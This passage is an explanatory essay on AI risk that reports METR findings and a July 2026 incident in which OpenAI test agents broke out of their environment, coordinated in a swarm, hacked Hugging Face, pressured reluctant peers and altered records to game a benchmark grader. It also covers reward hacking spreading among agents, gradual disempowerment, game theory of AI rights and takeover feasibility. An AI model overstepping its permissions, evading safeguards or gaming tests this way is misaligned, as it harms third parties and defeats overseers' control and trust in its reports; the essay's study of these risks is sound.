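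Training can also reduce such behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test made of fictional dilemmas. This worked even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. As in the coin example, the model had learned something that earned the same score as good behaviour on the test but differed from it elsewhere.

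It is uncertain how widely the better methods generalise. Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's results show that values can sometimes carry over to a very different kind of situation, but Lindsey's remark is a reason not to count on it.

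### What agents do at work

Misbehaviour in ordinary use provides evidence that doesn't depend on invented scenarios. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, gathered such cases for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it privately about incidents. METR added cases of models cheating in its own tests, and put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment.

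METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions", some of them egregious, to complete the task or to appear to have completed it. Overreaching here means knowingly going beyond what the user allowed, for instance by getting around a safeguard or using resources without permission. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

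METR nonetheless judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had a motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. An agent may have this motive only because unauthorised helpers would be useful for getting a job done.

A much larger case followed two months later, in July 2026. OpenAI agents under test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to pass a benchmark, as Fatimah (2026) reported at the time in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. According to Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents of its own, the earliest from April, before the OpenAI case.

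The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which left an unusually full record of what they were trying to do. OpenAI published its account in August. On the same day, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research published an independent one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of these took part in the break-in. Some 95 per cent were copies of one experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release.

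Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out the answers by a shortcut, which made the break-in stranger. They had read about the benchmark and wrongly believed that an automated grader would also check how they had reached each answer and fail them for cheating, so they went looking for information about the grader. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed days earlier.

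OpenAI found signs of both training failures. During a training run that contributed to the experimental model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment, and the training then reinforced this behaviour, as it did with the boat. OpenAI had also trained agents to cooperate when it gave them a tool for doing so. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to cooperate, much as the agent in the coin game kept running right after the coin had moved. OpenAI believes that the agents without the tool were generalising from the cases in which cooperation was allowed.

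The agents tried to score well even though they were in a test, not in training, and so could not earn a reward. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, explained why in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. A model that tried hard only when it thought it was in training would be useless to customers, so its developers would start again. They keep the models that try hard in every setting. Bad habits from training can carry over in the same way.

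The transcripts also bear on the dispute over understanding, because the agents knew what people wanted and did something else, as MIRI's researchers had said could happen. One agent noted that the user "only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another recognised that the break-in was "outside intended scope", but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that the break-in was part of its assignment.

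A few agents called the break-in unethical and refused to join. One agent proposed sending the owner of a private dataset a polite email asking for access, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to get into a system. The break-in continued. So the agents had some restraining motives, as Amodei's picture allows, but these were inconsistent and rarely changed what the agents did. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that only three to six agents briefly considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none did.

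Some agents also influenced others. OpenAI describes one that considered running unauthorised code at Hugging Face but hesitated because its instructions didn't cover real harm to a real company. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission and carried on, although the second had no authority to give it.

Sumer Vaid studied this kind of influence in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing the cheat rejected did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour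 cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. These results make it harder to attribute the July events to one unusual model. They also mean that a test of a single agent can miss how that agent behaves in a group.

### Power-seeking, or cheating on a test?

Wijk and colleagues looked at the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
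|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Learning about the grader was the main reason for about 60 per cent of the agents. An AI model sorted the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but the pattern is still informative. Nearly every agent had a reason connected with the test, and two thirds also wanted access that might be useful.

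Cotra considers this general interest in resources one of the most worrying features. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents did a good deal for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons", without a specific idea of how it would help them cheat. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access, which they described as a capability that might help "the collective", their name for the group.

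Cotra also points to how long the agents persisted. A year earlier, a typical cheat took minutes. For example, an agent told to write a program would find the tests and alter them. In a case from METR's spring report, an agent that had accidentally crashed part of a test system spent a few hours trying to break into METR's own systems to restore it. The July agents pursued joint projects for days, and some of these would have taken weeks to produce results.

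The agents were also willing to help each other. Some volunteered for experiments that were useful to the group but could ruin their own chances. One still had a large budget of computing time left. It hesitated, then gave in to pressure from the others and reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought that the grader would fail it whatever it did, so it was giving up less than it might seem. Another agent, which had proposed this kind of experiment, backed out when its own turn came because the risk to its task was too high for what the group would learn.

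An agent with a plain drive to survive would not behave this way. Theory predicts only that an agent will want to keep going when this serves its goal, not that it will have such a drive. Once an agent believed that it couldn't pass, it had little reason to continue, and many of these agents had come to care about whether the others passed.

Platformer quotes Cotra as writing that, compared with the cheating known six months before, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her impression, not a measurement, of how far the agents' motives and ambitions had moved. She also mentions that the agents hardly thought about people at all, which points the other way. They tried to alter the records of their actions to fool the grader, not human investigators. Cotra suspects that this was an accident of what they had read. If they had learned that humans check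 the results, they might have put the same effort into deceiving humans.

*Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* gives one of the weaker deflationary readings. Newport wrote it before the August reports. In his view, careless testers had let an unpredictable language model carry out a quirky plan. He thought the model was trying to get the answers to the test and that nothing fundamentally surprising had happened. We now know that the agents already had the answers, and that hundreds of them worked together to get around a grader. Newport is right that no malice was involved, but few people who worry about takeover think malice is necessary.

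Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that talk of autonomy or intent conveniently moves the blame from OpenAI to its models. OpenAI did make serious mistakes, and by its own account an internal team had noticed early signs in May. But a company can be negligent about a system that also pursues the wrong things, which if anything makes the negligence worse.

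Eryk Salvaggio makes a better point in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. A thousand agents are mostly one model run a thousand times, so they can all make the same mistake. The 97 agents interested in the grader are therefore more like one observation repeated 97 times than 97 independent observations. Salvaggio overstates the case, however, in saying that OpenAI had turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms. OpenAI says that the safeguards were reduced, and according to Wijk and colleagues, nobody had built the experimental model to misbehave or to comply with every request.

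The strongest case for playing down the incident comes from a commentator known as prinz, whom ndurner quotes with approval in *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*. Prinz argues that the models were "means-misaligned, not ends-misaligned", meaning that they used forbidden methods to pursue the goal OpenAI had given them but had no other goal. They were loose for days and, as far as anyone knows, only looked for ways to pass a test. The researcher Herbie Bradley adds that reward hacking doesn't imply the more dangerous properties that instrumental convergence predicts, such as self-preservation and resistance to correction.

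Much of the record supports this. When Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out, those whose reactions Wijk and colleagues quote did not fight to get back in. One thought about making a new access key, then decided to wait. Another thought the error message meant the server was busy. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure in the same benchmark could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product. A fixed drive for power would presumably not depend so much on the setting.

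But the distinction is less reassuring than it seems, because Hinton and Omohundro's argument was always about power as a means to other goals. Passing a test is a fairly harmless goal, yet two thirds of the agents in the sample sought infrastructure or credentials in general. OpenAI had allowed them neither, so these agents did seek power in order to cheat.

The agents' goals may have changed too. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect whatever might be useful to the group. One of them wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". The shift was small, since the group still aimed to beat the benchmark, but it is some evidence against the claim that the agents' only goal was to do what OpenAI had asked.

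The incident is not an example of the last of Thorstad's three claims, that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. An agent trying to pass a test has little use for power once the test is over. METR said in the spring that it knew of no egregious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios, and that still fits what the investigators found about these agents' motives in July. So far, the evidence shows agents taking what they have no right to in order to complete a task. Any estimate of how much they would take for a larger task, or for one that never ends, is an extrapolation.

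It is unclear why the agents behaved this way. One popular explanation is that a hacking test prompts a model to act like a hacker. Cotra thinks the impossible tasks mattered more, and mentions a biology task in which an agent lacked a tool it needed and also broke out of its containment. Settling the question would require running the experimental model again on impossible tasks unrelated to hacking, but OpenAI has closed off access to the model, and the investigators could not query it. Cheating is not limited to OpenAI's models. In a recent study of hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, Platformer reports.

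## Would a more capable AI compete with people or trade with them?

An AI that wants resources could get them by selling things, as companies usually do. The standard argument that a superhuman AI would trade with people rests on comparative advantage. Economists since David Ricardo have used this principle to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything.

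Suppose an AI can make either 100 tools or 100 meals in an hour, while a person can make either 1 tool or 5 meals. The AI gives up one tool for every meal it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a tool. If the AI needs 5 meals for its customers, it can make them itself and give up 5 tools, or trade the person 2.5 tools for them. The person then gets 2.5 tools for an hour's work instead of 1. The trade leaves the AI with 2.5 more tools than it would otherwise have, and the person with 1.5 more.

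Improvement alone would not end the AI's reason to trade. If it learned to make 1,000 tools or 1,000 meals an hour, it would still give up one tool for each meal it made. If it improved only at making tools, it would give up 10 tools for each meal, and the person could ask for far more tools per meal than before. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue on these grounds that people and AI could go on trading long after AI has become better at every kind of work. The economist Noah Smith has made a similar case for human jobs. He thinks AI will be so good at its most valuable tasks that using it for anything else would be a waste.

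### What it costs to keep a person

The example also limits what the person can earn. The AI won't trade more than one tool for a meal, because it could make the meal itself by making one fewer tool. A person who makes 5 meals an hour can therefore earn at most 5 tools an hour. Suppose the land and energy that support the person could instead run another machine that makes 100 tools an hour. Whoever owns the land would gain 100 tools an hour by replacing the person and lose at most 5. In this narrow sense, the person is worth keeping only if they use less than a twentieth of the land and energy the machine needs.

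Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both traders exist. It explains how they should divide the work, but not whether each will produce enough to support itself.

The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull carts as well as ever, and there was always some price at which a farmer would have hired one. But that price no longer covered the horse's hay and stable, and a farmer with a tractor could use the hayfield for something else.

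Unlike horses, people own property, including nearly all the land and power stations. Someone who owned the field in the example could rent it out for up to 100 tools an hour and live much better than by cooking. People with only their labour to sell would be in immediate trouble. Owners would be in trouble too if AI systems, or the people who controlled them, stopped respecting property rights.

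### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky disagrees with optimists who think a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that much by leaving a gap for us. In proportion, this is like asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion, for $77. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of the loss doesn't give the AI a reason to leave the gap, just as it doesn't give Arnault a reason to hand over the money.

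Yudkowsky also doesn't think we could trade for the sunlight. That would be like trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would get that much pleasure from it, he can buy one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence would likewise compare what people could produce with their share of the sunlight to what it could produce with the same light, and it would be surprising if people could produce more.

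An AI content with one solar panel in the woods wouldn't bother anybody, but its developers would count it as a failure and build another. Yudkowsky expects them to keep going until they build an AI that always finds a use for more energy.

He is right that even a favour that takes few resources needs a motive, but the motive could be very weak. Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, a little under a thousandth of his fortune. If a superintelligence devoted a thousandth of the Sun's light to things it only slightly cared about, they would get about two million times as much light as the Earth receives. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligences might well care about us slightly. People also have an advantage over the countless other causes such an AI could support, because people already exist and the AI has to do something about them.

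Yudkowsky doubts that developers know how to give an AI even this much concern. The evidence from real models is mixed, since a few of the agents in the July break-in had scruples about it but seldom acted on them. An AI with a slight concern could also care about something that only resembles human welfare, and might be satisfied with keeping a few thousand people, or detailed records of human brains.

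An AI might also spare people because it would lose more than it gained by getting rid of them. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but doesn't, because even the small expense would exceed the gain. Similarly, an AI might leave us alone if we could do it modest damage and it could easily get atoms like ours elsewhere. This protects us only as long as we can do that damage, so it depends on how decisively an AI could win.

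### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect the worst often say that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could do a lot for us, such as clearing out pipes, finding leaks inside walls and chasing other insects off crops. We can't get these services by force, because force would only kill the ants.

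Ants would also be cheap to employ. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if the food is sugar. For $5 a day they could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner in America charges about $35 an hour. But we can't tell ants what we want or promise to pay them for it. If we could tell them that they would find a plate of honey in the garden once they all left the house, both sides would gain.

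AI systems can talk to us, so an inability to communicate won't prevent trade. Grace concedes that at some point we may be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do things that we can't. Her argument shows that a great difference in power doesn't by itself make trade pointless. But trading with ants would be worthwhile because they need very few resources, whereas people need farmland, housing and heating.

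### Can the law make peace pay?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could give people and AIs a reason to keep trading. An AI is currently its developer's property. The developer may delete or retrain it at any time, and has good reason to do so if the AI partly pursues its own goals. A capable AI with such goals would therefore have a reason to strike first.

They describe this as a game in which people and AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so people shutting the AI down counts as one. The payoffs are invented, and their order matters more than their exact values.

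| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking as well and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and people face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to attack wouldn't help much, because no court would remain to punish a side that broke it and won.

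If AI systems had a right not to be shut down, people would still make them work but would have to treat them better. Salib and Goldstein show that this arrangement is fragile, because whatever the AI gains, people lose. People must keep more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving the AI alone, and the AI must get more than 1,000 to prefer it to fighting. That is possible with 5,000 to share, but if we lower the prize for a one-sided attack to 3,999, no division satisfies both sides.

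They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. An attack could win up to 5,000 but ends the game. The two sides can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001.

In this calculation, an exchange in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally mean only that more exchanges are needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking is better again. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. A small chance each time that the other side will stop trading has the same effect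 as a discount. So contracts keep the peace only if both sides are very patient and expect the trade to last.

Even then, both peace and war are stable outcomes, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and think that granting the rights would let people show that they mean to cooperate. But people would have to grant them while they were still the stronger side, when they would also be most tempted to crush a rival that was growing stronger.

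War also destroys things that both sides want, which leaves room for a deal. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both gain from any peaceful split that gives each more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, it can expect 76 per cent from a war and people only 4. There is still a surplus to share, but people might have to settle for little more than 4 per cent. If the AI could kill people and leave everything else intact, there would be no surplus.

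Salib and Goldstein acknowledge such limits. Their proposal would not restrain an AI that could defeat us without loss to itself and had no use for our work. It also fails if the AI is short of something that people need to live. An AI short of energy would do best to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers, because people can live without chips. This is a real possibility, but chips need electricity, so an AI that got more chips would soon need more power as well.

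There is some evidence that trade makes groups of people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could have replaced the other with machines that did the same work for less.

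An AI that can own property can use it to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold some rights that people have, including privacy and, because an AI can copy itself in moments, reproduction. They expect their proposal to matter mainly for systems of roughly human ability, which could do great harm but would face serious risk if they tried.

### Competition among AI systems

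That game treats all AI systems as one player, but there may be many, with different goals and owners. Hinton thinks competition among them would make things worse. In *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*, Heren quotes him asking us to suppose that one superintelligence "just has a slight desire to have more copies of itself". Copies need computing power, so the systems that grab more of it would outcompete those that don't. This argument requires less foresight from an AI than his point about control as a subgoal, which he repeated in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

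One ambitious AI system can end up with most of the computing power even if all the others are harmless and none changes its goals. Suppose 100 systems start with equal amounts of computing power. Ninety-nine are content with what they have, and the other doubles its computing power every year. After seven years it has 128 times as much as it started with, more than the other 99 combined.

Hinton expects such a contest to produce the "nasty properties" that people inherited from small warring bands of apes, such as fierce loyalty to the group and a willingness to kill outsiders. This is more speculative, because those traits suited animals that lived in small groups and took many years to raise their young, and AI systems might compete in quite different ways.

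In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued more generally that competition will lead companies and armed forces to adopt whichever AI systems give them an edge, and to hand those systems more and more decisions. He argued that natural selection will then favour systems that are good at replacing people, deceiving others and gaining power, whether or not anyone wants those traits.

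Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass on their differences, and that those differences affect how many copies they leave. AI models differ, and a copy inherits everything from the original. But for now people decide which models to copy and run, so the models that spread are the ones developers and customers like. This is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, and breeders have made dogs much safer to live with than wolves.

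But breeders can select only for traits they notice. Reward hacking shows that selection can produce unwanted traits even when people control it. Hinton's contest would also require AI systems to get computing power without anyone's consent, or owners who willingly give more to whichever system seeks the most. The contest would end if someone, such as a government or a single dominant AI, controlled the supply.

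### Losing influence without an enemy

Competition could also push people aside even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they can't function without them. Companies need workers, so they pay wages, which workers spend on what they want. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

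If AI can do nearly all the work, people lose much of the influence they have as workers. A company that insists on human decisions will lose business to one whose AI decides faster and better. Less money then goes to workers, and their strikes and boycotts lose force. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' work less, so it has less reason to care what they think. Companies that profit from the change can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change.

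In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable and may even grow richer, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. The cook in the earlier example would be in this position if the landlord raised the rent to what a machine could pay. None of this requires an attack, and making each AI obey its developer wouldn't prevent it.

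One objection is that somebody has to receive the profits. If people own the AI systems, those owners will be very rich, and power will have moved from many people to a few, but people will still hold it. That would be a serious problem, but a different one from AI competing with people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely, so the systems may make the decisions even if people own them.

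Human work might also keep its value for longer than expected. As farms and factories became more efficient in the twentieth century, their products became cheaper and took up a smaller share of the economy. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI could have the same effect on whatever it does well, leaving a larger share for work that still needs people. This would help only if some such work remains, even if the sole reason is that customers prefer a human nurse or musician.

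The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that in gradual scenarios like this one, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality, he argues, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Their expectations matter as much as what has already happened, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it if they all withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

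Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. That explains why resistance would be hard, but not why it would fail. Jedlička is right that this leaves more possible futures than a steady decline. Some are no better, since a country that protected its people's jobs and influence might still fall behind one that didn't.

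## Could AI systems take control from people?

An AI with good reasons to take control could still lack the means. People who think a superhuman AI would have the means usually mention its speed, its skill at persuasion, and its ability to copy itself, pool what the copies learn, and help build still better AI. Today's systems have all of these to some degree.

### Digital and biological minds

Hinton's change of mind in 2023 came largely from comparing how computers and brains store knowledge. A neural network's knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Two computers can start with the same weights and train on different books. Each calculates how its own books should change the weights. The computers then average their changes and apply the result, so both sets of weights reflect training on all the books. The same method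 works with thousands of computers.

People can't share knowledge by averaging their connection strengths, as copies of an AI model can, because everyone's neurons are different and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. People have to use words instead, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. Copies of a model with a trillion weights can exchange trillions of bits each time they average them. The weights can also outlast the computer, since anyone who has stored them can run them on another one. Hinton acknowledges that brains use far less energy.

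For now, models pool their learning in this way mostly while developers are training them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July shared what they found by writing messages, as people do, which was still enough for hundreds of them to work together for days. Each copy also needs chips to run on, so an AI can't multiply faster than it obtains computing power.

### Longer and longer tasks

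Taking control from people would be a long project. METR measures how long a project an AI can manage by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it has a 50% success rate. The model itself may need only minutes.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase a year. Another year at this pace would bring the horizon to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Growth used to be slower. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since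 2019.

The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that uncertainty about the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent but could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

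Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam is criticising the extrapolations, which other people made from general capability scores, but the gap is large enough to matter.

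Models are also weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best designs improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. Planning against human opponents is presumably more like this kind of work than like repairing software.

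A 50% success rate is also not much use for taking control from people. A ten-step plan in which each step works half the time would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An agent writing software can try again when its program fails, but one acting against people's wishes may not get a second try, because its first failure could alert them.

### AI that helps to build AI

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much each generation of AI helps to build the next. Suppose the first generation takes ten months to build. If each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, the tenth takes about six weeks, and in theory any number of generations would fit into 50 months. But if each takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, because the easy discoveries run out faster than AI's help grows, the tenth takes nearly two years. AI can therefore help researchers greatly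 without setting off an explosion.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

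The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the forecaster who expected this soonest had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change, so the forecast's reliability depends heavily on an estimate that ranges from 1.3 to 3.

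The speed-up may have a less dramatic explanation. After METR's report, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's progress also doubled once, in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach models to reason. Nobody attributed that doubling to AI systems doing research, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's doubling came a year later and looks much the same. If it had the same cause, it may be a one-time gain.

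In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is now fairly sure that AI will soon automate AI research, but much less sure that progress will then keep accelerating, which he says "could go either way". Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and the doubling of speed so far doesn't rule out a shortage of computing power slowing them later. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times faster, and he thinks society couldn't cope with that.

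OpenAI has published a different sign of acceleration, in its models' perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. It is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. In natural logarithms, that means perplexity went from falling about 2 per cent a year to falling about 14 per cent.

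The kink in the curve may also have an ordinary cause. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, according to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, and the kink comes just when the delayed human work arrived all at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, and sees no matching break in two broader indices of what models can do. Perplexity also leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan still writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

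### Talking people into things

An AI that can't act in the physical world could still persuade people to act for it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and with 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers moved people's views by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more. AI was also nearly three times as effective at getting people to give real money to charity.

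Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in a setting closer to daily life than a conversation with someone people know will try to persuade them. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case shifted opinion by 21 points, but outside an experiment people can decline to have that conversation.

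Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for large real-world effects and found no evidence of any, even though every political campaign now has access to persuasive models. But an AI trying to gain control wouldn't have to swing an election. The trust of a few people in important positions might matter more, and the AI might lie to them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. We learn little about manipulation from studies of political opinion.

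### Power stations, chips and robots

AI runs on machines that people build and maintain. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, which depend on equipment that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes. An AI that got rid of the people in this chain, or lost their cooperation, would soon stop working unless it had replacements for them.

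Robots are the obvious replacements for human workers, and they are improving. Researchers have used language models to direct robots in household tasks, and car makers have tested humanoid robots in their factories. But repairing a power line after a storm is much harder than moving parts around a well-run factory, and the world would need enormous numbers of robots that can do such work before it could do without people.

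A superhuman AI might design a better robot or factory in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to mine the metal, pour the concrete and wait for test results. Greater intelligence would not make a material corrode faster, so a test that needs a year of corrosion would still take a year. Good simulations can shorten the wait, but only where people or AI already understand the process well enough to simulate it.

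Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at RAND, an American institute that advises governments, looked for a way AI could kill everyone in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered whether an AI could use nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate interference with the climate to kill even people in remote places. They couldn't rule out extinction, but they couldn't show that an AI would succeed either, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, and these disasters would take time to unfold, so survivors could respond.

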